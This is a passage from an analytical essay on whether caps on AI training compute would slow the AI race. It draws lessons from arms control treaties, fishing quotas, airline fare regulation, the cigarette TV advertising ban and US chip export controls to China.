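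A single-run cap could even make some research easier. In Whitfill and Wu's second model, algorithmic progress depends on how many experiments a company can run near the size of its latest model. If a cap halves that size and leaves the research budget unchanged, the company can run twice as many of these experiments. It would then learn faster how to get more from models of the permitted size. Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest this benefit is limited, because developers could not use methods that help only in larger models.

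A cap on total research compute is harder to get around than a cap on final training runs because developers cannot use money saved on final runs to run more experiments. If OpenAI had lost 90% of its research compute in 2024, the remainder would have covered its final runs and almost nothing else. The company would have had to train smaller models, run fewer experiments, or both.

It is hard to tell from published research how tight a total cap would need to be to slow progress. At the chip prices and efficiency that Denain and Wu assume, all the experiments behind Barnett's 36 innovations would cost about $4 million, roughly a thousandth of what OpenAI spent in 2024 on research compute other than final runs. If companies need that much additional trial and error to make progress, even a moderate cap could slow them, but if much of the spending goes to less useful work, a deep cut could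 have little effect on new methods.

Neither cap would stop a company from giving its existing models more time to reason, unless a total cap also counted the inference used in research.

### Whether a cap would lead to a surge

Critics of caps worry about an overhang, in which chips and methods build up under a cap and companies use them all at once when it ends, too quickly for safety researchers to keep up. Chips can also accumulate without a cap. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* reports that growth in training runs had slowed while companies kept building data centres, which left room for a fast rebound. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* reports that OpenAI has committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. A cap on training runs alone would let companies keep buying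 chips for inference, many of which they could later use for training.

AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that a surge will happen only if the cap ends suddenly or fails and developers can then catch up with where they would have been. If the largest training run would otherwise have grown 4.5-fold a year, a two-year freeze would leave it at about a twentieth of the size it would have reached. Two years of progress might arrive in months if developers could make up that difference at once, but they would stay two years behind if they could only resume growth at the old rate.

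AI Impacts expects something in between. A developer learns from each generation of models how to train the next, and would miss some of those lessons by making a large jump in size. Slower progress also means less revenue and investment, and weaker AI tools for researchers.

Developers could have many unused methods to draw on, or only a few. If algorithms kept improving at the historical rate of about 2.8-fold a year, efficiency would rise about eightfold in two years. Gundlach and colleagues put the past rate at 2.1-fold and attribute only 12% of the gains to methods that work equally well at any scale. If only those methods kept improving, efficiency would rise about 1.2-fold in two years. That estimate is probably too low because it leaves out better data and reinforcement learning, and because researchers might still find some methods that depend on scale.

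Methods developed under a cap may also be of little use afterwards. Researchers who can't train larger models have less reason to care whether their methods work at larger scales. Barnett thinks strict caps could shift research towards methods suited to smaller systems. But a shortage could also push companies to try risky ideas for saving a lot of compute, which they may neglect when they have plenty. If this led to a fundamentally more efficient design that also worked at large scale, the surge after the cap could be bigger than past trends suggest. AI Impacts doubts this because companies already have strong reasons to look for such designs.

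Governments can control how a cap ends more easily than what researchers discover under it. A cap could end abruptly if a law expired, a court struck it down or a government feared that a foreign rival was pulling ahead. It could also fail if inspectors could not reliably detect large training runs. To avoid a jump when a cap ends, AI Impacts suggests raising it gradually or replacing it with audits that include safety tests. If the cap rose fourfold a year, for example, training runs would grow slightly more slowly than they did before it, although methods developed in the meantime could still make each run more productive.

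## What arms treaties did to military rivalry

Most measurements of compute come from companies that faced no cap, whereas governments have often competed under treaties that limited some weapons but not others. Historians know what those governments built instead of the limited weapons. But governments often sign treaties when they already want to spend less, so some of the restraint that follows would have happened anyway.

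### More weapons or better ones

In *Arms Races*, the political scientist Samuel Huntington (1958) distinguished races in quantity, in which states add more of the weapons they already have, from races in quality, in which they replace those weapons with better ones. He argued that races in quantity are more likely to end in war.

A race to build larger forces takes more and more money and people from civilian life. Governments stir up hostility towards the rival to justify the sacrifice, and eventually war may seem no worse than continuing the race. A race to build better weapons costs less because the new weapons mostly replace old ones. British naval spending fell from £12.8 million in 1859 to less than £11 million in 1867, while the navy was replacing wooden ships with ironclads.

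New weapons also tend to even out rivals' strength, because each one restarts the race. In 1908 Britain had 63 older battleships and Germany had 26. But Britain had recently introduced the Dreadnought, whose heavy guns made those ships obsolete, and it led in Dreadnoughts by only 12 to 9.

Huntington thought that treaties seldom disarm anyone. They close off some areas of competition and "direct that competition into other channels", which he saw as the main benefit of a good treaty. Since most successful treaties limit numbers, they push rivals to compete on quality, which he considered safer. He feared that bans on new weapons would push rivals to compete on numbers instead. A ban on long-range missiles, for instance, might have set off a race to build more aircraft and bases.

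When the Federation of American Scientists reprinted the essay in 1987, its editors classified the 12 finished races on Huntington's list:

| Kind of race | Ended in war | Ended in a treaty | Petered out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity only | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Quality, at least in part | 1 | 3 | 2 |

This fits Huntington's theory, but it is weak evidence because four of the five races that ended in war ended in the Second World War. The 1987 editors also suggested that the causation could be reversed, since a government that expects war soon wants more of today's weapons, while one that expects years of peace can wait for better ones.

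### Battleships and cruisers

After the First World War, the three largest naval powers planned to expand their battle fleets. The Japanese parliament had voted for eight battleships and eight battlecruisers, and Congress had approved the biggest naval programme in American history, according to the U.S. Naval Institute.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 stopped most of the battleship building by the United States, Britain and Japan. The American proposal behind it would halt the three battle fleets at about half the size that US Navy planners had suggested, according to an account from Kansas State University. Under the agreed 5:5:3 ratio, Britain and the United States could have about 525,000 tons each, and Japan's fleet would eventually total 315,000 tons.

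The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Washington Naval Treaty* notes that the treaty did not limit how many cruisers, destroyers and submarines navies could build. For cruisers, it limited only size, to 10,000 tons, and gun caliber, to 8 inches. *Treaty Cruiser*, a history of these ships, describes a new race to build them, which Japan began in 1922 and the other four signatories soon joined. Talks to stop the race failed in 1927.

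The London Naval Treaty of 1930 closed much of the gap in earlier naval limits. It allowed the United States 18 heavy cruisers, Britain 15 and Japan 12, and limited the tonnage of destroyers and submarines. It also capped each destroyer at 1,850 tons, which prevented navies from building larger ships and calling them destroyers, according to EBSCO's *London Naval Treaty*.

The cruiser race was probably much smaller than the battleship race it replaced. The London treaty allowed the three powers 45 heavy cruisers, which would weigh at most 450,000 tons in total. If the battle fleets would otherwise have been twice as large, the Washington treaty prevented almost 1.4 million tons of battleships, about three times the weight of those cruisers. Tonnage is only a rough guide to cost, but *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) also finds that the great powers spent less on large warships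 for over a decade, though they continued to arm in other ways.

It is harder to know how many of those battleships anyone would have built without the treaty. The historian Mawdsley notes that the victors of the war considered their naval programmes too expensive. According to the U.S. Navy, voters in several of these countries had already turned against high military spending. Many Americans also believed battleships were becoming obsolete, which Huntington thought made them easier to limit.

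No treaty limited the armies of the First World War's victors, yet France cut its army from 32 divisions to 20 during the 1920s, and Italy cut its own from 30 to 21. Much of the naval restraint might therefore also have happened without a treaty.

But the treaty probably did contribute, because each navy could cut its plans knowing the others would do the same. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* reports that the head of the Japanese delegation accepted limits partly because they would also shrink the American fleet. This reassurance was gone by 1934, because Japan's leaders were no longer willing to accept a smaller navy. A new naval race with the United States followed and ended in war in 1941.

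### Missiles and warheads

The Interim Agreement of 1972, usually called SALT I, froze the number of American and Soviet long-range missile launchers, on land and in submarines, for five years. It allowed the United States 1,054 land-based missiles and the Soviet Union 1,618, according to the Pentagon's OSD Historical Office. The Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* notes that the agreement did not cover bombers or the number of warheads.

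The freeze mattered more for the Soviet Union. The United States had not added a missile since 1967, while the Soviet Union had about 1,500 land-based missiles and was adding some 200 a year, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Five more years at that pace would have brought it to 2,500, almost 900 above its ceiling, though nobody knows whether it would have kept up that pace.

Meanwhile, the United States was fitting its missiles with MIRVs, sets of warheads that separate in flight and hit different targets. By the late 1970s, 550 of its land-based missiles carried three warheads each, and 496 of its submarine missiles carried about ten. The country still had 1,710 missiles, as it did in 1967, but they could now hit about 7,300 targets, up from 1,710. The Soviet Union later deployed its own MIRVs.

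The United States was already testing MIRVs, which put several warheads on one missile, before SALT I limited launchers. The treaty therefore did not cause American engineers to turn from launchers to warheads, although it is often cited as a case of such redirection. The encyclopedia entry *SALT Treaties* says that the talks began a year late, in 1969, and that the United States successfully tested MIRVs during the delay. The negotiators then left MIRVs unrestricted. Officials in Washington had debated whether to stop, and the Wilson Center's history of the talks, *Diverting the Arms Race*, calls the decision to go ahead "the MIRV mistake".

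MIRVs were a cheaper way to threaten more targets, since a government didn't have to build a new missile for each target. They were also more dangerous. Suppose an attacker needs two warheads to be sure of destroying one missile in its silo. Destroying 100 missiles would then take 200 single-warhead missiles, but only 20 missiles with ten warheads each, so both sides would have a reason to fire first in a crisis. This is a problem for Huntington's view that competition in quality is safer, although no such crisis occurred.

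There is also no good evidence that SALT I lowered total military spending. American spending did fall in the early 1970s, but mainly because the war in Vietnam was ending. An essay republished by the National Institute for Public Policy (2021) argues that the United States and the Soviet Union watched each other's weapons closely, but that this did not make their rivalry an arms race. If so, a limit on one side's weapons would not necessarily have given the other a reason to build less.

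### Nuclear tests

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 is a clearer example of a treaty that redirected military rivalry. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but they could still test underground. The two superpowers had carried out roughly 570 tests by the end of 1963, and they carried out almost 1,200 more, all underground, before they stopped in the early 1990s. They averaged about 30 tests a year before the treaty and about 40 after it, though no later year came close to the 1962 peak of about 175.

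Underground testing, which the 1963 treaty still allowed, was much safer for the public because most of the radioactive material stayed underground. It was also more expensive, since engineers had to dig a deep shaft or tunnel for each test. The United States and the Soviet Union had already tested underground before 1963 and faced public anger over fallout, so they might have moved some tests underground without a treaty.

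In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) lists test bans among the ways the United States tried to limit the growth of nuclear arsenals. The 1963 test ban treaty limited fallout but did little to slow the growth of arsenals or the arms race. Weapons designers kept testing new warheads, including those for MIRVs.

### Treaties followed by reductions

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, also signed in 1972, limited each superpower to 200 interceptors for shooting down incoming missiles, and later to 100. It banned the obvious substitutes, including interceptors based at sea, in aircraft or in space. Neither country built a nationwide defence while the treaty was in force.

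Without the treaty, both sides might have spent heavily on defences and then on extra warheads to overwhelm them. But these defences were expensive and unreliable, and the United States closed its only site in 1976 even though the treaty allowed it to stay open, so it may not have wanted a much larger system. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) also finds that the Nixon administration had several aims in the negotiations, including gaining an advantage over the Soviet Union, so the treaty was partly a way of competing.

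The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty had a disappointing effect on offensive weapons. The United States built MIRVs (multiple warheads on one missile, each able to hit a separate target) partly to get past Soviet missile defences, yet it kept adding them after the treaty had limited those defences to a token number.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 went further by eliminating a whole class of weapons, land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed almost 2,700 of them by 1991. Both had been deploying such missiles in Europe earlier in the decade, so without a treaty they would probably have kept most of them for at least a few more years. Similar missiles on ships and aircraft remained legal, but no build-up comparable to the cruiser race followed.

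Larger cuts followed. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986 and has roughly 12,000 today. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation gives SALT I some of the credit because it prepared the way for the first reductions. But the Cold War was also ending, and in the autumn of 1991 the American and Soviet presidents announced that they would withdraw thousands of short-range nuclear weapons without a treaty. Military spending fell in both countries too, but the INF missiles had accounted for only a small part of it.

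The treaties also weakened once relations worsened. The United States and Russia abandoned the INF Treaty in 2019. A year after invading Ukraine, Russia stopped taking part in inspections and data exchanges under New START, the last treaty limiting long-range warheads, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*. CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past* describes the treaty's five-year extension, which ran out in February 2026.

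This pattern suggests that the limits were more a result of good relations than a cause of them. In a recent book, Vaynman argues that a change of leader or social unrest at home can also open the way to an agreement between rivals. The INF Treaty, for instance, came two years after Mikhail Gorbachev took power. Huntington thought it was a mistake to separate arms from politics, since successful treaties usually settled other disputes as well. The naval treaty of 1922, for example, was part of a wider settlement in East Asia. It is therefore hard to say how much of any reduction in rivalry is due to the limits themselves.

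### What inspectors give away

Coe and Vaynman ask why arms treaties are so rare when both sides could save money by signing them. The usual answer is that each side fears the other will cheat. A state could prove its compliance by letting inspectors look wherever they wanted, but the inspectors may also learn how to defeat the state.

Their model has two states. One of them, B, can arm in secret, and the other, A, can respond with an attack or an arms build-up of its own. A deal would save both sides these costs, and A can pass the savings on to B as a reward for complying. In a given period, a secret effort to arm costs B an amount k and succeeds with probability λ. Success is worth G to B, compared with being caught and punished. A notices an unsuccessful effort with probability τ. Leaving out a small discount for time, B will keep its promise if

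[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k,

where S is the largest reward that A can offer. The expression in square brackets is the chance that the cheating comes to light, either because A notices it or because B succeeds and everyone sees the new weapons.

Suppose λ is 20%, G is 80, k is 4 and S is 20. Cheating then brings B an expected gain of 12, so the chance of exposure must be at least 60%. To reach that, A must detect at least half of B's unsuccessful efforts. If its spies and satellites detect only 30%, a deal will need inspectors. But if inspections thorough enough to detect half would also show A how to win a war easily, A would rather attack than keep the deal. B will then refuse the inspections, and there will be no deal.

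In Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal would always be possible if inspectors could learn only whether a state was cheating, no matter how tempting cheating was. Coe and Vaynman therefore attribute the lack of arms treaties to the other information inspectors learn, rather than to distrust alone.

The treaties of the 1920s and 1930s fit this account. Battleships were huge and took years to build, so spies and newspapers could keep track of them. Armies and air forces were harder to monitor because conscripts could quickly become soldiers and aircraft factories could switch to bombers. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed how few supplies it had, which might have made France doubt Britain's promise to protect it.

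Satellites later made it possible to count missile silos, and Coe and Vaynman argue that this is why SALT I succeeded after a similar proposal had failed in 1964. The missiles covered by the INF Treaty were mobile, so satellites were not enough. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime anywhere", then realised it could not accept them itself. Negotiators solved this by limiting inspectors' access. At one Soviet missile factory, for example, a sensor could show whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing the design of other missiles.

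But a state may refuse inspection even if it is not cheating. Iraq obstructed inspectors in the years before the 2003 war, although it had given up its banned weapons programmes by 1996. Coe and Vaynman conclude that Saddam Hussein feared the United States would use what the inspectors saw to overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons.

The difficulty of inspection may also help explain where competition goes after a treaty. Satellites could count silos but not the warheads inside each missile. Distant instruments could detect nuclear tests in the atmosphere but could not always distinguish a small underground test from an earthquake. In both cases, negotiators did not restrict the activity that was harder to monitor. If this is typical, limits tend to push rivals toward activities that outsiders know less about.

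### How far the comparison applies to AI

Ferguson thinks the comparison with the Cold War is close enough to guide policy. He describes one AI race among companies and another between the United States and China, and calls for a détente based on AI arms control. He expects that if the two countries competed less, American companies would also face less pressure. But the détente of the 1970s is a mixed precedent, since warheads multiplied on both sides under SALT I.

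Other analysts doubt that ordinary arms control would work for AI. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Vaynman and Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Nuclear weapons need special facilities that outsiders can observe, but military and civilian AI are often the same technology, so inspectors would have to look into a country's economic secrets as well as its military ones.

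Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies. It would enforce standards, such as watermarks or separate hardware, that make military systems easy to tell apart from civilian ones. These standards could make later limits on military AI easier to check. The cartel would not slow the race by itself, because members could still improve their models as fast as they liked.

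The comparison with battleships is more encouraging for limits on hardware, because large data centres are also expensive, conspicuous and slow to build. But inspectors would have to check how the chips are used as well as count the data centres, since the same chips can serve customers or train a new model. Those checks might reveal a company's methods to the inspectors.

Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that AI development is not a race, because it has no finish line and a leader's discoveries soon help its rivals. DeepSeek, for example, released a reasoning model four months after OpenAI's first. Huntington made a similar point about weapons, noting that the Soviet Union tested a hydrogen bomb only ten months after the United States. If leads are this short, a country gives up less by accepting a limit. Arbel and Tokson therefore keep international agreements as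 an option. They admit that recursive self-improvement could make a lead last, but doubt that it would.

The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that hostile states won't limit weapons they consider critical to their goals. Huntington also found that states agreed more easily to limit weapons that mattered less. If leaders in Washington and Beijing believe that AI will decide their rivalry, it will be among the hardest things to limit. The weaker side may also distrust proposals for limits. Between 1905 and 1912, Britain made almost all the proposals for a naval agreement with Germany, and the Germans saw them as attempts to end the race while Britain was ahead. China could see an American proposal for a pause in the same way.

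The biggest difference between arms races and AI races may be what makes them dangerous. Jervis argued in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* that if arms control is supposed to prevent war, any theory of it has to start with what causes wars. A cap on compute limits quantity, and would push developers to compete on quality by finding better methods. Huntington welcomed that kind of shift because he was worried about war between states. But a new AI system could itself cause a disaster, through an accident or a loss of control, in which case faster innovation would add to the danger.

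In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about whether a faster AI race is more dangerous. Kreps argues that the main danger is a long period of uncertainty about what rivals can do, so a faster and more open race could be more stable. Brundage argues that speed itself is dangerous because it leads companies and countries to neglect safety. If Brundage is right, a compute cap would reduce the danger only to the extent that better methods didn't make up for the lost compute.

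## What happened when other industries limited how firms compete

Rules have limited some of the ways fishing crews, airlines and cigarette makers could compete, but not others. Data on their catches, fares and advertising budgets show where these businesses put their effort, and researchers can sometimes compare them with similar businesses that faced no such rule. None of these industries was racing to invent something, so they are better evidence of how firms respond to a limit than of how fast a technology would advance under one.

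### Limiting boats, seasons or catches

Fishing shows the difference between limiting inputs and limiting outcomes. Regulators can limit inputs, such as the number of boats, the type of gear or the length of the season, or they can limit how many tonnes of fish crews land, which is the outcome that matters for the fish stock.

Suppose ten identical crews each catch 10 tonnes a day, and a regulator wants a total catch of 1,000 tonnes. The regulator could close the season after ten days, close it once the fleet has landed 1,000 tonnes, or give each crew a quota of 100 tonnes. Then suppose crews can buy bigger engines and better gear that let them catch fish twice as fast.

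| Rule | If one crew upgrades | If every crew upgrades |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-day season | It lands 200 tonnes and the others 100 each | Each lands 200 tonnes, twice the target |
| Fleet limit of 1,000 tonnes | It lands 182 tonnes and the others 91 each | Each lands 100 tonnes in a five-day season |
| Quota of 100 tonnes per crew | Each lands 100 tonnes | Each lands 100 tonnes |

A fixed season doesn't protect the fish, so the regulator has to shorten it, which makes speed matter even more. The fleet limit protects the fish but not the crews. The first crew to upgrade takes 82 tonnes from the others, but once every crew has upgraded, each lands the same catch as before and has a new engine to pay for. Only the individual quota removes the reason to pay for a faster boat.

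An outcome limit can therefore leave a race as intense as before if rivals still compete for shares of the permitted total. Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith, in *Slowing the race to fish*, warn that a limit on the whole industry's catch can even make racing worse. Crews spend too much on boats, horsepower and gear, and take more risks in an already dangerous job. They also land so much fish at once that a lot of it is frozen or canned instead of sold fresh at a higher price.

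In the Gulf of Mexico, regulators tried to manage red snapper with "mini-seasons" and high minimum sizes. According to *Quantifying the economic effects of different fishery management regimes*, crews discarded a lot of fish and rushed to catch what they could before the season closed, a practice called "derby fishing". In 2007 the regulators switched to individual quotas and dropped the seasonal closures.

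### Whether individual quotas slowed the race

Catch shares divide the permitted catch among crews or other groups. Economists had long believed that catch shares end the race to fish, but nobody had tested this systematically until *Catch shares slow the race to fish* (Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith, 2017) examined 39 American fisheries that adopted them.

They matched each fishery with a similar one that did not adopt catch shares at the same time, then compared how the spread of the catch over the year changed in each. For example, if crews in a catch-share fishery took two months longer than before to land most of their fish, and crews in the matching fishery took one month longer, the estimated effect would be one month. This removes the influence of factors that affected both fisheries equally, such as fuel prices.

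Crews under catch shares took about a month longer, on average, to land 80% of the year's catch, Birkenbach reports in *New evidence that catch shares slow the "race to fish"*. Some fisheries showed no clear change, partly because earlier rules had already lengthened their seasons.

In a handful of fisheries, the season became shorter. In most of them, crews caught several species, and the one in question sold for less than the others. Birkenbach and her colleagues suspect that crews caught the cheaper fish quickly to leave more time for the valuable ones. If so, even a rule that removed the race for each species could lead crews to rush for one species to save time for another.

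This is better evidence than most comparisons of an industry before and after a rule, but managers did not choose the fisheries at random. They often adopted catch shares after fish stocks had declined, seasons had shrunk and crews had overinvested, and some of these fisheries might have recovered anyway. Catch shares have also led to consolidation in some places, including New England, so having fewer competitors may explain part of the slowdown. The study measured the timing of catches, not spending or accidents, though a slower season probably reduced both.

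### Airlines that could not cut fares

From 1938 to 1978, the Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB) decided which airlines could fly between American states and what they could charge. It usually refused requests to offer discounts. *How Airline Markets Work...Or Do They?* (Borenstein and Rose, 2013) describes how airlines competed when they could not cut prices.

Regulated fares were much higher than they needed to be. In the mid-1960s, the cheapest ticket between Boston and Washington cost $24.65. An airline that flew only within California, and so was outside the CAB's control, charged $11.43 between Los Angeles and San Francisco, a route 59 miles shorter. One estimate for 1968 put regulated fares between 20% and almost 100% above long-run costs.

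The airlines nevertheless made only normal profits, because they spent the extra money competing for passengers. They offered better meals and more space, but they spent the most on newer aircraft and more frequent flights. Douglas and Miller (1974), in *Economic regulation of domestic air transport*, argued that this competition was largely zero-sum, because most of the passengers an airline gained by adding a flight came from its rivals.

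Suppose two airlines each run five flights a day on a route and share 1,000 passengers in proportion to their flights. If one adds a sixth flight, it gains about 45 passengers from the other. If the other then does the same, each is back to 500 passengers but carries about 83 per flight instead of 100. Airlines' actual incentive to add flights was probably stronger, because the airline with most of the flights on a route seems to have attracted a larger share of the passengers than of the flights.

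As a result, the regulated airlines flew with many empty seats. Between 1960 and 1965, airlines on the unregulated California routes filled more than 71% of their seats, over 15 percentage points more than the large regulated airlines did. If a 100-seat flight costs $2,000, the cost per passenger is about $28 when 71 seats are full and $40 when 50 are. At a fare of $40, the fuller flight makes a profit of about $12 per passenger and the emptier one breaks even.

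The CAB sometimes raised fares to restore profits. But a higher fare made each passenger more valuable, so airlines added flights to win them, which raised average costs instead of profits. By the early 1970s, the airlines filled fewer than half of their seats.

Limiting the number of competitors did not stop airlines from competing on service. The Civil Aeronautics Board admitted no new national airline after 1938, and in 1958 one or two airlines dominated 80 of the 100 busiest routes. Flights were emptier where more airlines competed, but rivalry in service continued even with only two.

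Under fixed fares, passengers got some benefits for their money, including more choice of departure times, but most seem to have preferred lower fares. *Airline Deregulation* (Bailey, 1992) reports that once airlines could set their own prices, travellers chose cheaper tickets over better meals and larger seats. Flights also became more frequent after deregulation, so fixed fares were not the only reason for airlines to offer frequent flights.

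### Cigarette companies without television

Congress banned cigarette advertising on American television and radio from 2 January 1971. Broadcasting had accounted for 69% of the cigarette companies' advertising, according to figures from the Federal Trade Commission (1996). The amounts below are in millions of dollars, not adjusted for inflation.

| | 1970 | 1971 | 1972 | 1973 | 1974 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
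| Television and radio | 217 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Newspapers and magazines | 64 | 158 | 159 | 158 | 195 |
| Other advertising | 33 | 92 | 98 | 90 | 112 |
| Total | 315 | 252 | 258 | 248 | 307 |

In the first year, the companies cut spending on broadcast advertising by $215 million and raised spending on other advertising by $152 million. They redirected about 71% of the money, and total advertising spending fell by a fifth.

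Researchers disagree about how long the TV advertising ban reduced spending on cigarette advertising. Doron's *How Smoking Increased When TV Advertising of Cigarettes Was Banned* (1979) says that spending stayed well below its earlier average for five years after the ban. But Qi's *The Impact of Advertising Regulation on Industry* (2011) finds that spending passed its pre-ban level within five years.

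The answer depends partly on what counts as advertising. The Federal Trade Commission's broader figures, which include free samples and payments to retailers, rose from $361 million in 1970 to $491 million in 1975. Consumer prices rose by almost 40% over the same period, so real spending in 1975 was about the same as before the ban. In 1976 it was about a fifth higher.

Qi built a model of competing cigarette companies to explain the recovery. The later journal version, *The impact of advertising regulation on industry*, attributes 26% of the rise in spending after the ban to learning and the rest to how competition between the companies developed over time. If the companies were learning how to use the remaining media, measuring in the first year or two of a limit would underestimate redirection.

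Cigarette companies kept finding new ways to compete. By 1993, coupons and other offers made up 42% of their spending on advertising and promotion, while newspaper ads made up less than 1%. According to the National Cancer Institute (2020), the tobacco industry spent $13.5 billion on advertising and promotion in 2005, roughly seven times what cigarette companies spent in 1970, adjusted for inflation. Much else had changed by then, so the ban does not explain the increase, but it did not put a lasting limit on spending.

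### Whether the ban raised cigarette profits

Many economists think that cigarette advertising mainly took customers from other brands. *The Effect Of The 1971 Advertising Ban On Behavior* (1999) finds that advertising had no significant effect on total demand before or after the ban, but made the industry more competitive beforehand. If so, the companies were in a prisoner's dilemma, and all would gain if none could advertise.

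The companies' behaviour fits this explanation. According to Doron, they offered in 1969 to stop advertising on television and radio by September 1970 if Congress exempted them from the antitrust laws that forbid competitors to make such agreements. A year earlier, a stockbroker had estimated that a ban would raise earnings per share by about 25% at R. J. Reynolds and by more than 60% at two smaller companies.

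Studies of what actually happened are less consistent. *Competition and the Cigarette TV Advertising Ban* (Eckard, 1991) used several indicators and concluded that the ban reduced competition. *The effect of marketing regulations on efficiency* (Iwasaki and Tremblay, 2009) compared the industry's costs from 1963 to 2002 with the cheapest mix of production and marketing that could have supported the same sales. It found that companies had spent too much on broadcast advertising before the ban and benefited from having to stop, though by its own account this is only an indirect test for a prisoner's dilemma. Two earlier studies of tobacco share prices found no sign that the ban made the companies more valuable, but another found that it did.

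The ban also ended about $50 million a year in free airtime for anti-smoking messages, which broadcasters had been required to run to balance cigarette commercials. Cigarette sales per adult had been falling, but rose by almost 4% between 1970 and 1973. Any rise in profits could therefore have come from selling more cigarettes as well as from weaker competition.

The advertising ban may also have protected established cigarette companies from newcomers. Doron argues that entering the market would be extremely difficult for new firms without national advertising, and *Effects of a Television and Radio Advertising Ban* (1986) finds that smokers became more likely to keep buying the same brand. A leading AI company could similarly support a common rule because it would protect the company's position, whether or not the rule slowed anyone down.

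### When rivalry moved and when it fell

How much rivalry shifted to other forms of competition depended on how good the substitutes were. Cigarette companies moved most of their television budgets to magazines and posters within a year, and adding flights was an effective way for airlines to win passengers without cutting fares. When a later legal settlement banned outdoor cigarette advertising, Saffer and Chaloupka (1999), in *Tobacco Advertising*, expected total advertising to change little because the companies could still use other media.

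Restricting some substitutes for price competition is not enough if firms can still use the most effective ones. The Civil Aeronautics Board restricted first-class and sleeper seats and barred airlines from flying non-stop on many routes, but it had no legal power to limit the number of flights, and it encouraged airlines to buy new aircraft. But competition in service does not always use up the gains from higher prices. Trucking companies, whose prices were also regulated, made unusually high profits.

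Rivalry fell most clearly where a rule divided what firms were competing for. Under catch shares, a crew could not increase its share of the year's catch by fishing faster, although it could still earn more by cutting costs or selling better fish. Fixed airline fares and the cigarette advertising ban did not divide customers among companies, so a company could still take them from its rivals. Some international air agreements came closer to catch shares by dividing revenue between the airlines on a route. An airline that has to share its revenue gains less from adding a flight.

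Reducing the prize can also weaken competition, because rivals have less to gain by spending more. The Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB) increased the prize when it raised fares, because each extra passenger became worth more to an airline. If fares had been lower, airlines would probably have flown fewer half-empty planes to attract passengers.

Whether a limit holds depends on enforcement, but a limit can hold perfectly without making the race less intense. The ban on broadcast cigarette advertising was easy to enforce because anyone with a television could spot a violation. Broadcast spending fell to zero, but the companies competed elsewhere. *Effects of Management Tactics on Meeting Conservation Objectives*, a study of groundfish off western North America, finds that limits on a whole fleet's catch generally kept fish stocks within their targets even without individual quotas. Adequate enforcement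 protected the fish, but crews sharing one limit still had a reason to catch fish before others did.

Individual quotas need closer monitoring than a fleet-wide limit, because a crew that can land fish secretly still gains by catching more than its share. Inspectors have to know each boat's catch as well as the fleet's total. A rule that gave each AI company its own allowance would likewise require monitoring each company.

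### Why an AI prize is harder to divide

A fisheries regulator can decide before the season how many tonnes crews may catch, then give one crew the right to 1% of that total. The right is useful to the crew because the fish will still be there next week. In an AI race, nobody knows what the prize is worth, when someone will win it or whether there will be a single prize. It could also go largely to one winner, especially if recursive self-improvement let a small lead grow. A company that suspects its rival is about to win everything can't count on a share being left for it later.

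Compute is easier to divide, but it is an input. Companies with the same number of chips could still compete by getting more out of them, just as a fishing crew limited to a fixed number of days could buy a faster boat. A ceiling on capability or risk would limit the outcome, but companies might still race to reach it first and win customers.

A closer equivalent to catch shares would divide what the winner gains, for example by requiring it to share profits or give rivals access to its best model. In the two-developer game at the start, slowing down became the best reply to a slow rival when the loser received 60 instead of nothing. But the winner would have to keep its promise to share after it no longer needed its rivals' cooperation. A company with a decisive lead in AI might have little to lose by breaking that promise, whereas a fishing crew that breaks the rules can lose its quota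 for the following year.

Part of the AI race is competition for customers in a large existing market, where a customer lost this month can return the next. In this respect, AI companies resemble airlines and cigarette companies more than fishing crews. If a rule stopped them from releasing more capable models, they could compete through lower prices, faster service or advertising, which would probably be less dangerous than hurried research. But they could also spend the revenue on more internal research, unless the rule covered that too.

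## What AI developers have done under limits so far

AI companies already work under some limits. The United States restricts the chips that Chinese companies can buy, the European Union puts extra duties on developers of the largest models, and in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic held back some of their own training and releases. Unlike experiments and older industries, these cases involve the actual competitors and the actual stakes. But none of these limits restricted every competitor, and the companies control most of the information about the voluntary ones.

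### Chips that American companies may not sell to China

In October 2022, the US Department of Commerce stopped Nvidia from selling its best AI chips to China. The rule covered chips that combined high computing speed with fast links to other chips. These links matter because developers spread a large training run over thousands of chips, which constantly exchange results.

Nvidia responded with two chips for the Chinese market, the A800 and the H800, which did AI calculations as fast as its best chips but had slower links between chips. A year later the department limited computing speed too, which ruled out both. Nvidia then released the H20, which has about a seventh of the computing speed of its H100 but faster memory, making it poor for training but good for inference. American officials blocked the H20 in April 2025 and allowed it again that summer. In December they said Nvidia could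 sell the stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers.

The seller therefore redesigned its product twice to fit the wording of an input limit. Each new chip was worse than the one it replaced for at least some purposes, so the limit still had an effect. But Chinese companies never faced a complete ban on useful hardware.

China's government has promoted domestic chips, such as Huawei's Ascend series, and in 2025 it discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's H20. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried and failed to train a model on Ascend chips, then returned to Nvidia's chips for training while using Huawei's for inference. If the report is accurate, domestic chips replaced the restricted ones sooner for inference than for training.

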